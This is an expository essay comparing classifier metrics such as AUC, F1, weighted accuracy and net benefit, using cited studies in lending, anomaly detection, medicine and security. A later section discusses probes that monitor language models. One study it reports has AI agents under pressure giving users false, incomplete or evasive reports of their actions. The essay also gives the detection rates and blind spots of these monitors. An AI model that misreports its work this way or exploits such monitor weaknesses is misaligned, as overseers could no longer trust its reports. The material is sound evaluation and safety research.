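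Lombardo and colleagues tested whether average costs are good enough when the cost of a mistake varies from case to case, as it does with loans of different sizes. Their metric, weighted accuracy, is the weighted share of correct labels, where each positive case has a weight of 1 − c, each negative case has a weight of c, and c is the cost share. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the expected cost to the cost of getting every case wrong. It therefore ranks classifiers exactly as expected utility does when costs are the same for all cases in a class.

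In their example, 20 of 100 cases are positive and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A classifier that catches 15 positives and raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of 65%, below the 80% for labelling everything negative. Its weighted accuracy, which counts each positive nine times, is 71%, against 31% for labelling everything negative. Labelling everything positive, which they don't consider, scores 69%, so the classifier adds little.

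The tests with varying costs involve predicting which telephone customers will leave and which borrowers will default. The loss from a miss depends on the customer's bill in the first problem and on the size of the borrower's credit line in the second. For each combination of prevalence and cost ratio in a grid, Lombardo and colleagues drew 100 samples of 200 customers. For each sample, they made 201 sets of predictions, flagging from 0 to 200 customers at random. They then compared each metric's ranking of the 201 sets with the ranking by total cost.

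Weighted accuracy tracked total cost closely in nearly every combination, even though costs varied a great deal between customers. Accuracy tracked it closely when mistakes on the more common class were also the more expensive ones, and MCC and balanced accuracy did so mainly when m was close to 1. F1 tended to rank classifiers in the reverse order when false alarms were the more serious problem.

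This test is weaker than it looks, because classifiers that flag customers at random all sit near the diagonal of the ROC plot and differ mostly in how many people they flag. The test shows whether a metric favors the right amount of flagging, but little about whether it can distinguish a good classifier from a slightly better one. A second experiment has a similar problem. Lombardo and colleagues generated 101 candidates from the curve TPR = FPR². They give its area as 2/3, but it is 1/3, so every candidate is worse than chance except the two at the ends, which give everyone the same answer. F1 always ranked flagging everyone first, and weighted accuracy ranked the constant answer with the lower misclassification cost first. Their "AUC" in these experiments is balanced accuracy, the one-threshold version. The full AUC could not have ranked the 101 candidates, because they are points on a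 single curve.

Lombardo and colleagues added a few very large customers to the telephone data. Weighted accuracy began to diverge from total cost when 2% of the customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue. It still tracked total cost when the large customers brought in no more than about 40% of the revenue, or made up at least 5% of all customers. When a few cases account for most of the cost, no metric calculated from the confusion matrix can work well, because the total depends on which cases the classifier gets wrong. For such problems, Dyrland and colleagues recommend giving each case its own utilities and adding up the results.

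### The AUC on real data

Anomaly detection allows a direct comparison between the AUC and performance at the threshold users need. A detector learns what normal cases look like and scores new ones by how unusual they are. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, report that antivirus vendors tolerate a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 1 in 10,000 or less. At a fixed FPR, ranking detectors by true-positive rate (TPR) is correct whatever the misclassification costs, so a study can check the AUC's ranking against it.

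Škvára and colleagues tested four detection algorithms, with 42 settings in all, on 172 variants of 36 public datasets. Averaged over datasets, the AUC and the TPR at a fixed FPR ranked the algorithms in the same order. A method that measures the distance to the nearest normal cases came first, with an average rank of 1.56 by AUC and 1.52 by TPR at an FPR of 1%. The isolation forest came last, with 3.55 and 3.64. The researchers conclude that the AUC isn't a particularly bad way to compare algorithms in general.

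Agreement is weaker within a single dataset, where a user has to pick one detector and its settings. The Kendall correlation between two rankings is the share of pairs they order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. Between the AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 1%, it averaged 0.65, so the two metrics ranked roughly 17% of pairs in opposite orders, ignoring ties. At an FPR of 5%, it averaged 0.69, or about 15% of pairs.

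The loss was smaller than these figures suggest. The table shows how much TPR a user loses, as a share of the best available TPR, by using another measure to choose the detector. In the last two columns, the training data was contaminated with 5% anomalies.

| Measure used to choose | Loss at FPR 5% | Loss at FPR 1% | Loss at FPR 5%, contaminated | Loss at FPR 1%, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
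| AUC | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Area up to an FPR of 5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| TPR at FPR 5% | none | 4.5% | none | 4.6% |
| TPR at FPR 1% | 2.2% | none | 3.7% | none |

The loss was 1% to 5% even though one pair in six was ranked differently, which suggests that most of the reversed pairs were close or did not involve the best detector. A small percentage loss of TPR can still mean a larger percentage loss of expected utility. If m is 25, a detector with a TPR of 0.5 at an FPR of 1% has a t − m f of 0.25, and losing 2.4% of its TPR reduces t − m f by nearly 5%.

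Škvára and colleagues call the AUC the worst of the practical measures they tried, but their results don't quite support this. On clean training data, choosing by AUC worked better than choosing by the TPR at an FPR of 5% when the user needed an FPR of 1%, and better than choosing by the TPR at 1% when the user needed 5%. The TPR at the wrong threshold can therefore mislead more than an average over all thresholds. The area under the curve up to an FPR of 5% beat both the AUC and the mismatched TPR, because it uses more of the data than a single point does and ignores most of the thresholds that nobody wants.

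Studies that weight errors by their consequences give mixed results for the AUC. In the radiology comparisons by Halpern and colleagues, the better test usually had the higher AUC, but in the study by Flores and colleagues, the best breast cancer model did not have the highest AUC.

Differences between classifiers also look smaller on the AUC's scale. *Evaluating software defect prediction performance (2019)* compared classifiers that predict which parts of a program contain bugs, using both the AUC and the H-measure, which averages over one fixed distribution of costs. The paper treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if they differ by less than a small margin, such as 0.01, and warns that the two metrics need different margins because AUC values vary much less than H values. Likewise, the AUCs of the invented classifiers P and Q differ by 0.05, while their H-measures differ by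 0.14. A developer who uses one margin for both metrics will declare more ties under the AUC, including some between classifiers that differ noticeably in cost.

### A ranking that stays the same as prevalence changes

One defence of the AUC is that its rankings are stable. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, tested this with records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45% of whom reoffended. Li made 156 versions of the dataset, with prevalences from 8% to 83%, by dropping cases from one class and adding cases to the other. Li trained five kinds of model on each version, added a random guesser, and ranked the six by each of 18 metrics.

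On the original data, 14 of the 18 metrics, including the AUC, ranked a gradient boosting machine first. Precision and two others ranked a random forest first, and TNR tied the random forest with a linear model. Across the 156 versions, the variance of each trained model's rank was lowest under the AUC. For the boosting machine, it was 0.27 under the AUC, 0.59 under MCC, 0.70 under accuracy and 1.26 under F1.

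Stability is useful for describing how well a model separates two classes, and Li's complaint about metrics that rise and fall with prevalence is fair. But stability is the wrong test for choosing a classifier, because the right order can change with prevalence. When prevalence falls from 45% to 8% and the utilities stay the same, m rises more than ninefold. A ranking can also have zero variance without reflecting performance, as an alphabetical list of the models would.

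The comparison also favours the AUC because Li calculated the other metrics at a threshold of 0.5, which suits only equal gains. At the lowest prevalences, the models flagged almost nobody at that threshold, so the instability of F1 partly reflects a threshold that few users would keep. Li found that averaging the metrics over more and more thresholds made them steadier, but this steadiness comes from including thresholds that a particular user would reject.

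### Close contenders and small test sets

Any metric can show large differences between classifiers, and most disagreements between metrics concern classifiers that perform similarly, where chance also affects which one scores higher. Hand and colleagues warn that a classifier may lead on a finite test set by luck. The AUC has an advantage here because it uses the ranking of every case, whereas expected utility at one threshold depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls.

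Suppose the scores of two classifiers follow normal distributions with equal spread. On average, positives score 1 standard deviation higher than negatives under the first classifier and 1.2 higher under the second, so their ROC curves never cross and the second is better for every user. A developer tests each classifier on a separate sample of 100 positives and 100 negatives. If m is 1 and the thresholds are fixed in advance at their best values, comparing t − f picks the worse classifier about 23% of the time, while comparing AUCs does so about 18% of the time. The AUC is therefore the better guide here, even for a user who knows the costs exactly.

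When ROC curves cross, more test data can make the AUC pick the worse classifier more often. At a prevalence of 10% with m = 3, the invented classifier P has higher expected utility than R, but R has the higher AUC. If the developer tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 cases, R scores higher on expected utility by chance about 11% of the time, and higher on AUC about 81% of the time. With 10,000 cases each, the first figure falls almost to zero and the second rises above 99%, because larger samples reduce sampling error and R's true AUC is higher.

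A developer with a small test set might therefore compare classifiers by the area under the relevant part of the ROC curve, as the results for anomaly detectors suggest, and check whether the whole curves cross. The choice of test cases can matter more than either decision. In recordings of fetal heartbeats, Škvára and colleagues found that one setting of a detector had an AUC of 0.87 on one kind of anomaly and 0.02 on another, while a different setting had 0.74 and 0.99. Across their datasets, they then chose detectors on one kind of anomaly and used them on the others. Choosing by the TPR at an FPR of 5%, the measure of interest, still lost 3.7% of the best available TPR on average, compared with 4.8% when choosing by AUC.

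## AUC for rare events, in medicine and in AI safety

Users who chose anomaly detectors by AUC lost only 1% to 5% of the attainable TPR. They can lose far more when positives are rare, because the exchange rate m includes the factor (1-π)/π, the odds against a case being positive. These odds are 9 when one case in ten is positive and 999 when one in a thousand is. m therefore rises as positives become rarer, unless misses become worse in the same proportion.

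When m is high, only a narrow strip at the left of the ROC curve is useful. Even a detector that catches every positive does worse than flagging nobody if its FPR is above 1/m. With m = 10, no operating point with an FPR above 10% can beat flagging nobody, yet 90% of the FPR range that the AUC averages over is above 10%. With m = 1,000, the cutoff is 0.1%, and 99.9% of the range is above it.

### Two detectors for a rare event

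Suppose that one case in 1,000 is positive and that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Then D+ is 100, D- is 1 and m is 9.99. The table compares two invented detectors, S and T, on a million cases, 1,000 of them positive. Each detector has only one useful threshold.

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| AUC | 0.795 | 0.925 |
| Positives caught | 600 | 950 |
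| False alarms | 9,990 | 99,900 |
| Gain over flagging nobody | 50,010 | −4,900 |

T catches 350 more positives than S, which is worth 35,000, but its 89,910 additional false alarms outweigh that gain. Using T is worse than flagging no cases at all, because only 0.94% of the cases it flags are positive, just below the cost share of 0.99%. For S, the figure is 5.7%.

A TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10% look good on paper. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) attributes that impression to the base-rate fallacy. People see the high TPR, forget how rare real attacks are, and underestimate the number of false alarms. The paper also warns of alarm fatigue, in which security analysts who receive too many false alarms start dismissing every alarm. The table omits this effect, which would hurt T more than S.

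Marwah and colleagues propose a cost score, which is the expected cost per positive case, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit. It equals the number of false alarms per positive case plus the share of positives missed times the cost of a miss. S scores 50, T scores 105 and using no detector scores 100. On five security datasets, choosing thresholds by the cost score instead of F1 cut costs by 49% on average when false alarms and misses had unequal costs.

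Rarity alone does not make S the better detector, because a miss may be extremely harmful. Marwah and colleagues note that a missed ransomware attack may do several orders of magnitude more damage than a false alarm, while for port scans, in which someone probes a network for ways in, a miss and a false alarm may do similar damage. For each choice, the next table gives the number of false alarms that a miss must outweigh for that choice to be right.

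| Prevalence | S beats flagging nobody | T beats flagging nobody | T beats S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 17 | 105 | 257 |
| 0.01% | 167 | 1,050 | 2,570 |

If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, T is the better detector in every row. If the two mistakes are equally bad, neither detector is worth using at a prevalence of 1% or below. The AUCs are 0.795 and 0.925 throughout.

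### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers from 2024 and found that researchers seldom use measures that take account of costs. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT, and few papers reported a Brier score or log loss. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 78.8% of the papers with binary classifiers reported the AUC and only 33.6% reported accuracy. The area under the curve of precision against TPR, which many people recommend for rare events, appeared in 27.7% of the CHIL papers but in under 10% at the other two conferences.

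People checked only a handful of the papers that the language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had read. They found that its reports of accuracy and AUC were good, but whether a paper used precision and TPR as metrics in their own right was sometimes a judgement call.

A more powerful model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then confirmed the pattern, and its results suggested that the papers overwhelmingly concerned separate decisions. Flores and colleagues left this finding out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. It is weak evidence that most of the AUCs in these papers describe classifiers whose users have no quota to fill.

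### Guidance for medical prediction models

Current medical guidance still recommends the AUC, but for a narrower purpose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Both versions recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition.

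The group applied two tests to each measure. The first is whether the measure is proper, as the Brier score and log loss are. The second is whether it describes either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions with the costs properly included. Seventeen measures, including the AUC, pass both tests, and fourteen pass one. F1 is the only measure that fails both.

Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds" for the argument, made by several researchers, that the AUC misleads when a condition is rare. The AUC measures how well a model separates patients with the condition from those without it, regardless of misclassification costs. Like Dyrland and colleagues, they also object to assuming that a rare class is automatically a costly one to misclassify. Measuring separation helps developers because a model that separates patients poorly may need better predictors, whereas one with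 inaccurate probabilities may only need recalibration.

They add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether the condition is rare or common. T's AUC of 0.925, for example, correctly describes how often it ranks a positive above a negative, but T still does more harm than good. Following the guidance would reveal the problem, because net benefit is 0.0005 for S and slightly negative for T. Such small numbers are hard to read, so some evaluators divide net benefit by the prevalence. This gives exactly t − m f, which is 0.50 for S and −0.05 for T.

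Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate the measures on ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and can help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, the AUC was 0.91. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44.

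Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model's advantage over that policy at this threshold is worth about 14 extra true positives per 1,000 women, which is modest for an AUC of 0.91. Malignancy was common in this group, so operating on everyone was hard to beat, just as flagging nobody is when positives are rare.

The same data show why the guidance rejects F1. ADNEX underestimated the risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, the Brier score and log loss improved and the AUC stayed the same, but accuracy, F1 and MCC at the 10% threshold became markedly worse. The correction put more women above the threshold, so the model caught more cancers and raised more false alarms. This is an improvement for surgeons who accept nine false alarms per cancer, but those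 three metrics became worse because they weight missed cancers and false alarms more equally.

In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) report that searching the medical database PubMed for the F score finds fewer than 100 papers from 2013 and nearly 3,000 from 2023. They compare four invented cancer tests at a prevalence of 20%, for doctors who would order a biopsy if the risk of cancer were at least 10%.

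| Test | TPR | FPR | AUC | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.750 | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| Sensitive | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| Highly sensitive | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.48 | 0.146 |
| Extremely sensitive | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.730 | 0.48 | 0.151 |

F1 ranks the specific test first, although that test has the same net benefit, 0.111, as giving everyone a biopsy. Assel and Vickers criticize F1, but the AUC does little better. It ties the specific and sensitive tests for first place and ranks the most useful test third. Here m is 0.44, so the AUC weights false alarms too heavily, whereas with T it weighted them too lightly.

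At a prevalence of 9%, m is 1.1, and the AUC ranks the tests correctly apart from the tie. The rarity of a condition matters less than how far m is from 1, because the AUC trades the two errors one for one when each test has a single threshold. A rare disease can be serious enough that m stays near 1.

Another defence of the AUC is that studies can estimate it accurately for rare events if the data contain enough of them. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) reports simulations based on health records in which 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt. Errors in the estimated AUC depended on the number of attempts in the data, not their rate, and the bias was close to zero with 1,000 attempts. Precision and accuracy, however, depended on the rate of attempts even in large samples.

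This answers the worry that the AUC is unstable for rare events, but a larger study would only make the AUC more likely to rank T above S, as it did with R and P.

Ventura and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in the medical debate. They conclude that the AUC alone is insufficient when one class is much rarer than the other, and that researchers should routinely add metrics sensitive to the class balance. Van Calster and colleagues agree that the AUC is not enough, but would add net benefit. Net benefit is the better addition, because a metric can respond to prevalence and still misstate how much each kind of error matters, as F1 does.

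### Detectors that monitor language models

AI developers face a similar problem when they use classifiers to detect harmful requests, deception or false statements. Many of these classifiers are probes, small models that take a language model's internal activations as input. Papers on probes often call the TPR recall, and some report it at a low FPR alongside the AUC.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under pressure, for example from a message by someone in authority. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each agent's report to the user matched the record of its actions. They then passed transcripts through an open-weight model and trained probes on its activations to detect three kinds of deception: false claims, omissions and evasive wording. The table gives the results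 on real transcripts from Gemini models.

| Probe | AUC | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 2% | TPR at FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims only | 0.979 | 0.189 | 0.568 | 1.000 |
| Any of the three kinds | 0.943 | 0.179 | 0.359 | 0.744 |

The probe for false claims has an AUC of 0.979, but at an FPR of 1% it misses four in five of them. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a high AUC doesn't guarantee a high TPR when the operator can tolerate few false alarms. The estimates for the probe are rough because they rest on 37 transcripts with false claims, of which it caught 7 at the strictest threshold and 21 at the middle one.

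The TPRs are more useful for deployment because an operator can combine them with m. If the FPRs are shares of honest transcripts, the best of the three thresholds for the false-claims probe is the 5% one when m is below about 14 and the 2% one when m is between 14 and 28, and none of the three is worth using when m is above 28.

Zhang and colleagues set the FPRs per turn, where a turn is one step of the agent's work, and the TPRs per transcript. The transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so an FPR of 5% per turn could mean 0.8 false alarms per honest transcript. If an operator had to investigate each alarm separately, none of the three thresholds would be worth using once m was above 1.8. The real limit probably lies between 1.8 and 28, since several alarms in one transcript may need only one investigation. To decide whether to use such a probe, an operator needs false alarms counted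 in the same unit as the cost of handling them.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a language model writes. They report that their best probe had an AUC of 0.905 and a TPR of 0.72 at an FPR of 10% on long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

The AUC and the TPR mostly agree. The main results compare five detection methods on two language models and four datasets, and the two measures order the methods the same way in 73 of the 80 pairwise comparisons. The method with the highest AUC also has the highest TPR in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception is the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, where a simple linear probe has a lower AUC than a probe that also adjusts the language model's weights (0.864 against 0.875)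 but a higher TPR (0.688 against 0.648).

This is good evidence that the AUC can rank detectors sensibly for someone who accepts an FPR of 10%, but it is no evidence about stricter thresholds, and 10% is lenient. A detector with a TPR of 0.72 at an FPR of 10% is worth using at that threshold only if m is below 7.2.

Obeso and colleagues do not think their probes are ready for deployment, despite AUCs around 0.9. They cite the TPR of about 70% and an experiment in which the system stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold. Reducing false answers appreciably meant losing about half of the correct ones. The experiment is closer to what a developer needs to know than the AUC or the TPR, because it measures the loss in correct answers, which users care about.

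The fixed FPR has to be one the operator would accept. For example, at an FPR of 1%, S has a TPR of 0.60, while T can reach only about 0.10, by flagging a random tenth of the cases it would normally flag. At an FPR of 10%, T has a TPR of 0.95, while S reaches only 0.64, even if it flags some extra cases at random. T therefore ranks higher by TPR at an FPR of 10%, as it does by AUC. But with m close to 10, even a TPR of 1 would gain almost nothing at that FPR.

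A weighted error avoids the need to fix an FPR in advance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses one to develop probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google deployed. The error weights the FPR on ordinary traffic by 50, the rate of missed attacks by 5, and the FPR on harmless requests that look like attacks by 2. The team chooses each probe's threshold to minimise this sum on one dataset, then compares classifiers by the same sum on other data.

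For ordinary traffic, these weights imply an m of 10, almost the same as in the worked example. If we count only ordinary traffic and attacks, the weighted error is 2.5 for S, 5.25 for T and 5 with no detector. The weighted error ranks the three correctly, with T worse than no detector.

The weights are easier to debate when they are expressed as how many times worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. An m of 10 implies that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad if one request in 1,000 is an attack, and about 1,000 times as bad if one in 10,000 is. A company that knows roughly how common attacks are can calculate this ratio and check whether it agrees with it.

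Unlike the AUC, the weighted error can also be used here to compare the probes of Kramár and colleagues with language models that simply answer yes or no, and so have no threshold to vary. It also measures both at the settings that the developer would use.

Measuring false alarms at a fixed threshold also detects drift in scores. Kramár and colleagues found that some probes trained on short prompts raised too many false alarms on long ones. If every score on long prompts rose by the same amount, the AUC on long prompts would not change, but a threshold set on short prompts would produce many more false alarms.

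### The case for reporting the AUC anyway

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use the AUC as their main measure in *Beyond Liars' Bench* because they want to know how well a language model's activations separate truthful statements from lies, and the AUC measures this without a threshold. They acknowledge that a deployed lie detector would need strict limits on false alarms, which could penalise an honest model, and leave that question to future work.

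For research of this kind, the AUC is a reasonable choice. An AUC of 0.979 is strong evidence that the activations in the agent study contain a signal of false claims, even if nobody could use the probe yet. The AUC also doesn't depend on prevalence, which is useful because the share of positives in a test set is usually artificial. About 11% of the test transcripts in that study contained a false claim, and precision or F1 calculated at that share would not apply to ordinary use. The TPR at a fixed FPR is also independent of prevalence.

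The AUC is much less useful for measuring progress towards a deployable detector. Suppose the false-claims probe improved from catching 19% of false claims at an FPR of 1% to catching 60%, while its TPR at an FPR of 5% stayed at 100%. If we draw the ROC curve with straight lines between the reported points, this adds only about 0.005 to the area. Most readers would ignore such a small change in the AUC, even though the probe would catch three times as many false claims at the strictest threshold.

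A TPR at a low FPR is also not especially hard to measure when positives are rare. Estimating an FPR of 1% to within about a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 negatives, which ordinary traffic or routine patient records can supply. The shortage of positives limits the accuracy of the AUC as well as the TPR.

The main argument for the AUC is that it doesn't require costs, so people can compare classifiers before choosing thresholds. For S and T, however, its ranking is correct only if m is below 3.9. A developer who uses the AUC to avoid stating costs will recommend a detector that many users should leave switched off.

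Choosing between S and T also requires less knowledge of costs than this argument implies. S is the better detector for every m between 3.9 and 60, and above 60 neither is worth using. If at most one case in 1,000 is positive and a miss is at most 250 times as bad as a false alarm, then m is at least about 4. A developer who knows only those two bounds can therefore rule out T before settling on a threshold or an exact cost.
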